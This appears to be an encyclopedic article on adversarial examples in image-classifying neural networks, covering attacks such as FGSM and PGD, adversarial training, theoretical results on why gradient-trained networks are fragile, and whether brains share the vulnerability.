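# Adversarial examples in gradient-trained networks, and whether brains have them too

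## What adversarial examples are and how networks are trained

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns photographs. Someone takes a picture that a program labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the program then assigns the picture to an unrelated class, often with high confidence. Deep neural networks, which do most current image recognition, are vulnerable to such inputs, and more than a decade of work on defences has reduced the vulnerability without removing it. Researchers disagree about whether the brains of people and other animals are vulnerable too, partly because engineers train networks by gradient descent on batches of examples, and it is not clear that any animal learns this way.

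A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

### The 2013 finding

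Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so they used an optimiser that balances keeping the change small against making the wrong label fit well. With it, they made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found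 a slightly changed version that the network misclassified.

To test whether such a fragile spot is an accident of a particular training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then computed perturbations that fooled the first network on every test image. Those perturbations produced error rates of 26.2% in the differently sized network and 5.9% in the network trained on the other half of the data, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of about the same size. So the smallest perturbations carry over between networks, but rather weakly. When the team enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to 98% and 43% respectively, while noise of that size still produced error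 rates below 3%.

### How large a change counts as small

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make. Researchers measure it in two main ways. For a perturbation δ with $n$ components,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, so with ε = 4/255, every value may move by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm limits the change over the whole image, so an attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly. The usual limits for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are 4/255 in L-infinity and 2 in L2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. These limits aren't equivalent, since moving all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1,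 three times the L2 limit.

A budget means little without its norm and pixel scale (some papers write ε = 8 for what others write as 8/255). Both norms are convenient stand-ins for what a person can see, not measures of it. A large enough budget makes the limit pointless, because an attacker who can change each value by more than half the full range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square.

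### One step along the gradient

The optimiser of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output fits the correct label $y$ less well, where θ stands for all the weights. Working backwards through the layers then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The attacker keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

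$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a last step clips any value that has left the valid range. Discarding the sizes of the rates suits the L-infinity budget, which sets the same limit for every pixel, however weak its influence. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the most harmful choice is therefore to move every pixel to that limit.

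Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel in MNIST images by at most 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale (an L-infinity budget). People can still easily read the digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They explained this with arithmetic that needs no deep network at all. Take a classifier with a single score, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, hence 150,528 values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now change each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

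$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical movement of the score grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

The two perturbations are the same size in both norms, but the aligned one has 388 times the effect, and 388 is the square root of 150,528. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can move an image from 5% to 95%, while a shift of 0.015 moves it from 5% to about 5.1%. On a grey 28 × 28-pixel image, with the same weights, the aligned shift would be only 0.03.

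Random noise is therefore a poor test of adversarial vulnerability in any system. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified about half of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Training on random noise is also a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, FGSM still produced an error rate of 86.2%.

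Real networks are more complicated than the example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped the regions within which a network behaves exactly linearly, and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, with more bends between them than along a random direction. The example's arithmetic still shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain how deep networks behave.

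### Many small steps

Those bends also matter to the attacker, because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it was computed. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM causes error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32. Increasing the budget sixteenfold barely changes the error rate, probably because a single long step overshoots.

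Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and then repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

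Here α is the step length and Π is the projection. If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from its original, Π returns it to that limit. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity limit of ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255. They took seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test.

Nobody can be sure that such a search has found the worst perturbation. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended in many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated perturbations with a higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark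 attack.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks when the attacker runs them on the target with full knowledge of its weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one system and tries it on another. Transfer can work very well between very similar networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged their outputs. This ensemble misclassified 87.9% of the examples perturbed to fool a single member, compared with 91.1% of those perturbed to fool the whole ensemble.

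### Gradient descent and its batches

Training a network uses the same calculation as attacking it, turned around. The attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels so as to raise the loss. The trainer holds the images fixed and moves the weights so as to lower it. Each update has the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

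where η sets the size of the step and $B$ is the batch, the group of examples over which the trainer averages.

In full-batch training, $B$ is the entire training set. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, so the network would process all of them before each weight update. In minibatch training, $B$ is a random sample of a few dozen to a few thousand examples. With 256 images per batch, one pass through ImageNet yields 5,000 updates, each a noisy estimate of the full-batch update. Engineers train nearly all large networks with this version, usually called stochastic gradient descent. Online learning changes the weights after every example, in the order the examples arrive, which gives 1.28 million updates per pass. Because the order affects the result, a network trained on all the cat images and then all the dog images can end up with quite different weights from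 one trained on the same images mixed together.

An animal's experience arrives one moment after another, so online learning is the closest of these methods to its situation, though this doesn't settle whether brains compute anything like a gradient. Szegedy and colleagues trained their 2013 MNIST networks with L-BFGS, an optimiser that people normally run on the full batch, rather than with stochastic gradient descent.

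For every batch, the loss measures only errors on the training images themselves. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, standard training doesn't require a network to give the same answer on nearby images. Explanations differ on why training then produces networks that fail so close to the training images.

### Training against the attack

The obvious remedy is to ask for stability explicitly. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

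$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attack carries out the inner maximization, and training carries out the outer minimization. The trainer draws a minibatch, runs PGD on each image against the current weights, and makes an ordinary update using the perturbed images. For the next minibatch, the trainer computes new perturbations against the updated weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the procedure, with its extra gradient computations, takes 3 to 30 times as long as normal training.

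A network trained against a weak attack can remain vulnerable to a stronger one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM and cut one network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and have no robustness against PGD.

Such failures have made researchers wary of any single attack. Some defences only make a network look robust by hiding useful gradients from the attacker, which is called gradient masking. AutoAttack, now the usual test, therefore combines two refined versions of PGD with two other methods, one of which uses no gradients. It can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists one CIFAR-10 entry at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to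 that defence. Robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four strong, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on a random sample of 1,000 images. The attack had an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
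|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin-L, the best of the four, misclassifies 203 of the 1,000 images without an attack and another 174 under attack, which leaves an accuracy of 62.3%. Wang and colleagues had already reached a higher score, 71.0%, in 2024 by training a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. They used the same budget but a different sample of 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best accuracy under attack has risen from 45.8% in 2017, measured with PGD, to 73.71% in 2024, measured with the stricter AutoAttack. The 2024 network ranks first on RobustBench.

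Making a network robust also usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with normally trained networks of the same architecture and found the robust ones 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The largest gap was 20.5 points, and only one robust network did better than its counterpart, by a small margin.

### Three questions about brains

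"Do brains have adversarial examples?" runs together three questions that call for different experiments.

A brain has adversarial examples of its own if some change within a stated budget, fitted to that particular brain, makes its owner misjudge the image. A white-box attack, which uses the target's own gradients, would test this directly, but nobody has full access to the gradients of a living brain, so experimenters must work through substitutes. A substitute can make its target look much more robust than it is, as happened with a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and still scored 86.0% under seven-step PGD perturbations computed on a normally trained copy. Anyone with only that copy would have thought the network practically immune. But its score fell to 64.2% under perturbations from a separate,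 adversarially trained copy, and to 50.0% under those from its own gradients. A wrong answer is also harder to define for a person than for a network. A network's answers can be checked against human labels, but a person's need some other standard, perhaps the object in front of the camera or the same person's judgement of the unaltered picture.

Researchers can test whether a network's adversarial examples transfer to a brain by computing a perturbation on the network and showing the perturbed image to a person or a monkey. This is much easier than testing whether the brain has any adversarial examples at all. A clear error in response would also prove that it does, but a null result would leave open whether it has others of its own. A slight shift in people's guesses is weaker evidence than an outright error. Even strong transfer is limited evidence because, as Reznik and colleagues point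 out, it can arise when two systems correspond only in part.

If brains turned out to be far more robust than networks, the way they learn might not be the reason. Brains also differ from networks in their wiring, their sense organs and the experience they learn from, and any of these could be responsible. To show that online learning, or any other learning rule, was responsible, an experimenter would have to change the rule and hold the rest constant, which is routine with a network but extremely hard with an animal.

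## The view that the training procedure causes the vulnerability

On one view, networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of how engineers train them. Robust solutions to the same task would exist, but the usual training procedure would fail to find them. This view matters for brains because animals don't learn by going through a million labelled photographs in random order, so they might find a robust solution that networks miss.

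People sometimes say that networks are fragile because engineers train them "in batch mode", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that each weight update averages the gradients of many examples. It can mean that the training data are a fixed, shuffled and labelled collection, and that the weights stay frozen after training. Used loosely, it means only that the network learned by gradient descent, whatever the batch size. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the strongest results concern gradient descent itself.

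### Averaging over a batch

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, argued that training leaves many examples too close to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. An example's gradient is large while the network misclassifies it and shrinks once the network classifies it correctly, a process they called "evolutionary stalling". With two classes and the usual logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{q})$, where $q$ is the score in favour of the correct label. This factor is 0.88 for a misclassified example with $q=-2$ and 0.0067 for a correctly classified one with $q=5$, about 130 times less.

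When a batch contains one example the network misclassifies and one it classifies correctly, nearly all of the update goes into correcting the mistake. The correct example's score stays roughly where it was when the network first got it right. Even a score of 5 may not be safe, because changing each pixel by one brightness step in the direction that lowers the score can reduce it by more than 5.

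Rozsa and colleagues proposed a training method, Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG), that amplifies the weak contributions. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ at some layer, and $G$ is the length of the longest such gradient in the batch, BANG multiplies the example's contribution by

$$\left(\frac{G}{\|g_i\|}\right)^{s\,(1-\|g_i\|/G)}$$

where $s$, typically about 0.8, sets the strength of the correction. An example whose gradient is a hundredth of the longest gets a factor of about 38. It then counts for more than a third as much as the example with the longest gradient.

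On MNIST, FGSM steps of any length fooled two normally trained networks on 90.3% and 91.4% of the images they had classified correctly. Six networks trained with BANG were fooled on only 1.5% to 4.5%, and their accuracy on unaltered digits was still about 99%. But gradient masking may explain much of the improvement. A very confident network has almost no gradient for FGSM to follow, and Rozsa and colleagues had noticed in early trials that BANG made networks very confident even when they were wrong, so they added a countermeasure. A second attack, which doesn't rely on gradients, still found errors for 94% to 99% of the images, although it needed larger changes than it did with the normally trained networks.

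Even if the improvement is real, stalling doesn't depend on averaging. An online learner using the same loss also makes a large correction after a mistake and a tiny one after a correct answer, so mistakes still account for most of the total correction over a full pass through the data. The argument depends on the shape of the loss function, and a brain that learned online from its errors could stall too.

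### Where gradient descent ends up

Once a network gets every training example right, all the gradients are small, but the examples with the lowest scores still have the most influence, so further training mostly raises those scores. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, in a simple case, this process leads to a fragile network even though a robust network fits the same data.

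Their network has two layers and gives a single score:

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

Neuron $j$ takes a weighted sum of the input and adds a constant $b_j$, called the bias. It then applies the ReLU function, a standard choice in deep networks, which outputs zero if the result is negative and the result itself otherwise. The network classifies $x$ by the sign of $N(x)$. The training set has $m$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1. Each example consists of $d$ numbers and has L2 norm $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has magnitude around 1.

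The examples must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning the inner product of any two different examples is small compared with $d$, the inner product of an example with itself. Random points in many dimensions have this property, but near-duplicates don't.

The training procedure is gradient flow, the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero. Vardi and colleagues relied on an earlier result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about its implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. If all the weights and biases double, the score quadruples and every answer stays the same. Once the network has classified all the training examples correctly, gradient flow therefore keeps lowering the loss by letting the weights grow without limit. The proportions between the weights settle down, and they approach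 a solution of the maximum-margin problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Gradient flow reaches a solution that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, though it may not be the best solution. The KKT conditions are equations and inequalities that extend the "slope is zero" condition to optimisation with constraints.

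For a linear classifier, this would be good news, because the smallest weights that achieve a given score also put the boundary as far from the examples as possible. Vardi and colleagues showed with a small example that the two aims can conflict in a two-layer network. Let each of $d$ training examples have a single non-zero value, $\sqrt d$, each in a different position. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one neuron per example and output weights of +1 or −1, fit these data equally well:

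| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron $j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Score for the correct label, on every example | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | $2d+4$ | $d+1$ |
| L2 change that reverses the answer | at least $\sqrt d/2$ | at most $2\sqrt2$ |

With 10,000 input values, the two figures in the last row are 50 and 2.83. In the network with biases, an example activates its own neuron and leaves all the others well below the cut-off, so a small change can affect only one neuron. Without biases, the other 9,999 neurons are exactly at the cut-off. An attacker who adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 positions that belong to the opposite class raises the output of 5,000 neurons by 0.0004 each, for a total of 2, which is enough to turn a score of +1 into −1. The biases that protect the robust network add to the size of its weights, so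 a training procedure that favours small weights discourages them.

The theorem extends this beyond the example. Let $p$ be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different training examples, and let each label make up at least a fraction $c$ of the data. Assume that

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

Then for every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width, there is a vector

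$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \|z\|_2\le \text{constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}$$

with $\eta>0$, such that subtracting $z$ from any positive example makes the score −1 or lower, and adding $z$ to any negative example makes it +1 or higher. Vardi and colleagues also constructed a robust network for such data. If $p$ is at most $d/2$, a network with one neuron per example can classify all of them correctly, and reversing any answer takes a change of more than $\sqrt d/8$.

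The gap widens as the number of examples grows. If the examples are nearly orthogonal and their number grows in proportion to $d$, the harmful change stays below a fixed size while $\sqrt d$ grows. For random examples, the condition allows only about $\sqrt d$ of them (ignoring logarithms), and the harmful change then grows like $d^{1/4}$.

### Why the margin conditions force a small perturbation

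According to the KKT conditions, the weights of each neuron are a sum of training examples:

$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i$$

The coefficients $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates neuron $j$, 0 if it doesn't, and something in between at the cut-off. A neuron that raises the score therefore points towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones, while a neuron that lowers the score points the opposite way. So all of these neurons are sensitive to the same direction, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, which is the direction of $z$.

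Vardi and colleagues first prove that every training example has a score of exactly 1 in favour of its label. Subtracting $z$ from a positive example lowers the input to every score-raising neuron or leaves it unchanged, because the examples are too close to orthogonal for their overlaps to cancel the effect. It also raises the input to every score-lowering neuron. Some of these neurons may start below the cut-off, but the proof limits how far below. The first part of the perturbation brings them all up to the cut-off, and the rest increases their combined output by at least 2, so the score drops from 1 to −1 or less.

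The same $z$ works for every example, apart from its sign. It depends only on the training data, so two networks trained on the same data share it even if their widths and starting weights differ. This matches the observation that perturbations often transfer between networks. The theorem would still apply if a network kept training on the same data, so freezing the weights isn't the cause of the weakness here.

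Vardi and colleagues tested how far the result extends beyond its assumptions by training networks on random points with 100 to 1,000 input values. The largest training sets had about 31,600 examples, far more than the theorem allows. In every setting, at least 92% of the examples ended with scores within 10% of the lowest score, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ reversed the network's answers on all of those examples. Networks with 100 neurons were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

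### From training points to new examples

The theorem covers only the training examples, and people usually care about new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to data that fall into $k$ clusters, as photographs of animals might fall into breeds. Each cluster has a centre of length $\sqrt d$ and one of two labels, and random noise scatters the examples around the centre. Only the centres must be nearly orthogonal, not the examples, so the training set can be much larger, with many similar examples in each cluster.

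Frei and colleagues proved that a network satisfying the same KKT conditions classifies nearly all new examples correctly if the training set has at least $k(\ln d)^2$ examples. But a single vector reverses nearly all of these answers, and its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, where $c$ is the fraction of clusters that have the less common label. A robust network again exists, with one neuron per cluster, and reversing its answers takes a change of more than $\sqrt d/8$. Near a given input, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of one cluster, while the trained network responds to changes in all $k$ cluster directions.

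This is the strongest argument for blaming training, because gradient flow arrives at a fragile solution to the task even though a network of the same kind can represent a robust one. Making the network wider doesn't help. The fragile solution is also accurate on new examples, so good accuracy doesn't reveal the fragility.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Min and Vidal (*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, 2024) kept the clusters and gradient flow but changed the neuron. For an input of length 1, their polynomial ReLU multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights, where $p$ is now a chosen power. A neuron that points roughly towards many clusters therefore responds much more weakly than one that points straight at a single cluster.

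If a class has 50 orthogonal clusters, the cosine between the class's average direction and each cluster centre is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. At $p=3$, the extra factor reduces the response of a neuron pointing in the average direction to a fiftieth of its ordinary value at each centre, while a neuron pointing at a single centre keeps its full response at that centre.

Min and Vidal analysed two classifiers for data made up of clusters. One uses the average direction of each class, and the other uses the centre of each cluster. With $K$ clusters whose centres have length 1, an L2 change slightly larger than $1/\sqrt K$ can defeat the averaging classifier. The other classifier withstands almost any change up to $\sqrt2/2$, half the distance between two centres. For 100 clusters, these thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.71. Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights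 leads an ordinary ReLU network to the averages, and leads a polynomial ReLU network to the separate centres if its exponent $p$ is at least 3 but not too large. They proved the results about the two classifiers, but only part of the conjecture about training.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for exactly orthogonal clusters. They showed that after a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, with the output weights held fixed, each neuron's weights become a nearly even average of cluster centres. For the other half, Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, studied Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), the noisy clusters used throughout this work. They proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds a classifier with the greatest possible L2 robustness, even without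 adversarial examples in training.

The labels also affect robustness. Li and colleagues also trained the ordinary ReLU network to name the cluster instead of the class, like telling beagles from poodles rather than dogs from cats. A neuron that averages over clusters is of little use for that task. They proved that the network then learns the separate centres, and that grouping its answers back into two classes gives a classifier whose robustness is of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels also made networks more robust under standard training. There is therefore direct evidence that coarse labels, one of the things "a fixed, shuffled and labelled collection" might cover, contribute to the vulnerability.

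Another option is to change the loss. The worst L2 perturbation of length $r$ lowers the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by exactly $r\|w\|_2$, so a trainer can subtract that amount before computing the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) applies a loss of this kind to a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The model works out how to classify from examples in its input. The paper proves that gradient flow approaches the best achievable robust classifier if only the last layer is trained.

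Even in these simple settings, the vulnerability therefore comes from gradient descent combined with ordinary ReLU neurons, coarse labels, a loss that ignores nearby inputs, and data with many clusters per class, not from gradient descent alone. It is unclear how much of this carries over to photographs, which don't come in orthogonal clusters. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar clusters in the internal representations of pretrained networks, where the assumption of clustered data may be more realistic.

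### The step from networks to brains

Animals learn from examples that arrive in sequence, from moving scenes and mostly without labels, and their neurons may follow learning rules quite unlike gradient descent. If the standard training procedure makes networks miss robust solutions, brains might find them. It would be natural to cite two writers for this inference, but neither quite draws it.

Ian Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, concluded early that people are robust. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on common misconceptions, he rejected the claim that no one knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes. He allowed that people have illusions and cognitive biases, but wrote that they aren't affected by "the same kind of adversarial examples" as machine learning models. He argued from transfer that if brains made the same mistakes, images perturbed to fool a network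 would be optical illusions for people.

That argument is about mistakes that brains share with networks. The MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues could have low error rates under transferred perturbations without being robust, and the same could be true of a brain. Goodfellow didn't blame the training procedure. He reported that every model he and his colleagues had tested was vulnerable, including nearest neighbour, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. He thought that deep models fail because they behave too linearly.

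Gwern Branwen, an essayist, comes closer to blaming training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he calls people "largely immune to adversarial examples" and says that attempts to fool them need such large distortions that the errors hardly count. In his account, today's networks have far too few parameters, and their training settles into the nearest solution that works, which is full of memorised shortcuts. He proposes training vastly larger networks on small, varied data sets, with step sizes that repeatedly swing between high and low to push the network out of such solutions. He predicts that these networks would be immune to adversarial attacks, though he rates his confidence in the idea as "unlikely".

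Branwen's remedy still uses gradient descent with minibatches, which he wants to be as diverse as possible. He also doubts that brains owe their abilities to a special learning rule, since the biologically plausible rules proposed so far do no better than the standard method. The theorem of Frei and colleagues counts against one part of his case, because in their setting extra width doesn't make the trained network robust. The theorem doesn't cover his very large steps, since it assumes gradient flow, in which steps are infinitely small.

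Neither writer fills this gap in the argument, and the theorems can't fill it either, because a proof that every network trained in a certain way is fragile doesn't establish what happens to learners trained in other ways. Some of those learners are robust and some aren't, even on the data that the theorems use. For example, the data could consist of 100 tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, divided equally between two classes, with exactly orthogonal centres of length 100.

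| Learner | What it relies on | L2 change that reverses an answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, gradient flow | average of each class | about 10 |
| Polynomial ReLU network, gradient flow | separate cluster centres | about 71 |
| Nearest neighbour | stored examples | about 71 |
| Running sum of examples | sum of one class minus sum of the other | about 10 |

The figures follow from the geometry if the noise is negligible. Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses no gradients, would be robust on tight clusters. But Goodfellow reported that it is vulnerable on real images, which illustrates how much the theorems depend on well-separated data.

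The last learner in the table is closest to the popular picture of a brain. It sees one example at a time, in any order, and adds the example to its weights if the label is +1 or subtracts it if the label is −1. It computes no error. This rule resembles the old idea that a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. After enough examples, the weights point along the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, which is the same direction that Frei and colleagues used to fool their trained networks. The learner classifies new examples correctly but is exactly as fragile as the ReLU network.

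Moving scenes might still help an animal learn to give stable answers across small changes, because an object's appearance shifts slightly from moment to moment while the object stays the same. But those shifts come from movement and lighting, which cover only a tiny share of the possible directions in which an image can change. Stability under these changes is much weaker than stability under the worst small change, which is also why training on random noise gives so little protection against FGSM.

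Brains may not learn strictly in sequence, because people replay memories, as Branwen notes, and replay mixes old experiences with new ones. If the cluster theorems are any guide, a brain's vulnerability would depend on whether its learning keeps the varieties within a category apart or averages over them. An animal that learned one example at a time but only ever had to tell food from everything else might average just as the ReLU network does. Vardi and colleagues left open whether any other way of optimising a network is biased towards robust solutions. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem showing that the method brains use, whatever it is, favours robust solutions or non-robust ones.

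## The view that every imperfect classifier is vulnerable

The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues concern one training method for one kind of network. On a rival view, it hardly matters how a classifier learned. If it makes even a few errors on randomly disturbed images, most of those images will be close to errors because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. This argument doesn't depend on gradients, batches or neurons, so if it holds for networks, it should hold for brains too.

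### Concentration of measure

The geometry goes back to an old result about fences, that a circular plot of land needs less fence than any other plot of the same area. This is the simplest isoperimetric inequality, and similar ones hold in any number of dimensions. They also limit how slowly a region can grow. If a farmer moves the fence out by one metre all round, a circular plot gains less land than any other plot that started with the same area.

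Of all regions that cover half a sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when its boundary moves outward by a given distance, but in many dimensions even a hemisphere grows very fast. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, 50.5% of the surface is inside a given hemisphere or within 0.01 of it. In the 150,528 dimensions of a typical ImageNet input, the figure is over 99.96%. Nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator, wherever one draws the equator. This effect, called concentration of measure, puts any region with a fair share of the probability a short distance from almost every other point. For a classifier, the region that matters is its error set, the set of all inputs it gets wrong.

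### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this geometry to noisy images. They start from a clean image $x_0$ with $n$ pixel values and add to each value a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They assume the noise doesn't change the correct label. Let μ be the fraction of these noisy images that the classifier gets wrong.

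According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all error sets that contain a fraction μ of the noisy images, the slowest to grow is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If μ is below one half, it follows that

$$\text{median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is how many standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve one must go to leave a fraction μ of its area in the tail beyond that point. For μ = 1%, it is 2.33.

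The formula comes from the case where the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Along any single direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the noisy images must lie 2.33σ from $x_0$. Half of the noisy images are closer to the boundary than $x_0$ and half are further away, so their median distance to it is also 2.33σ. Any other error set containing 1% of the noisy images grows at least as fast as the half-space when points within a given distance are added to it, so at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of it.

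The L2 length of the noise is close to $\sigma\sqrt n$, which is 388σ for 150,528 values. If the noise causes an error once in a hundred tries, half of the noisy images have an error within 2.33σ, a distance 167 times shorter than the noise. If it causes an error only once in a million tries, the limit rises to 4.75σ, so cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only roughly doubles the distance.

| σ (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Length of the noise | Limit with 1% errors | Limit with 1 error in 10,000 | Limit with 1 error in a million |
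|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 155 | 0.93 | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| 0.8 | 310 | 1.86 | 2.98 | 3.80 |

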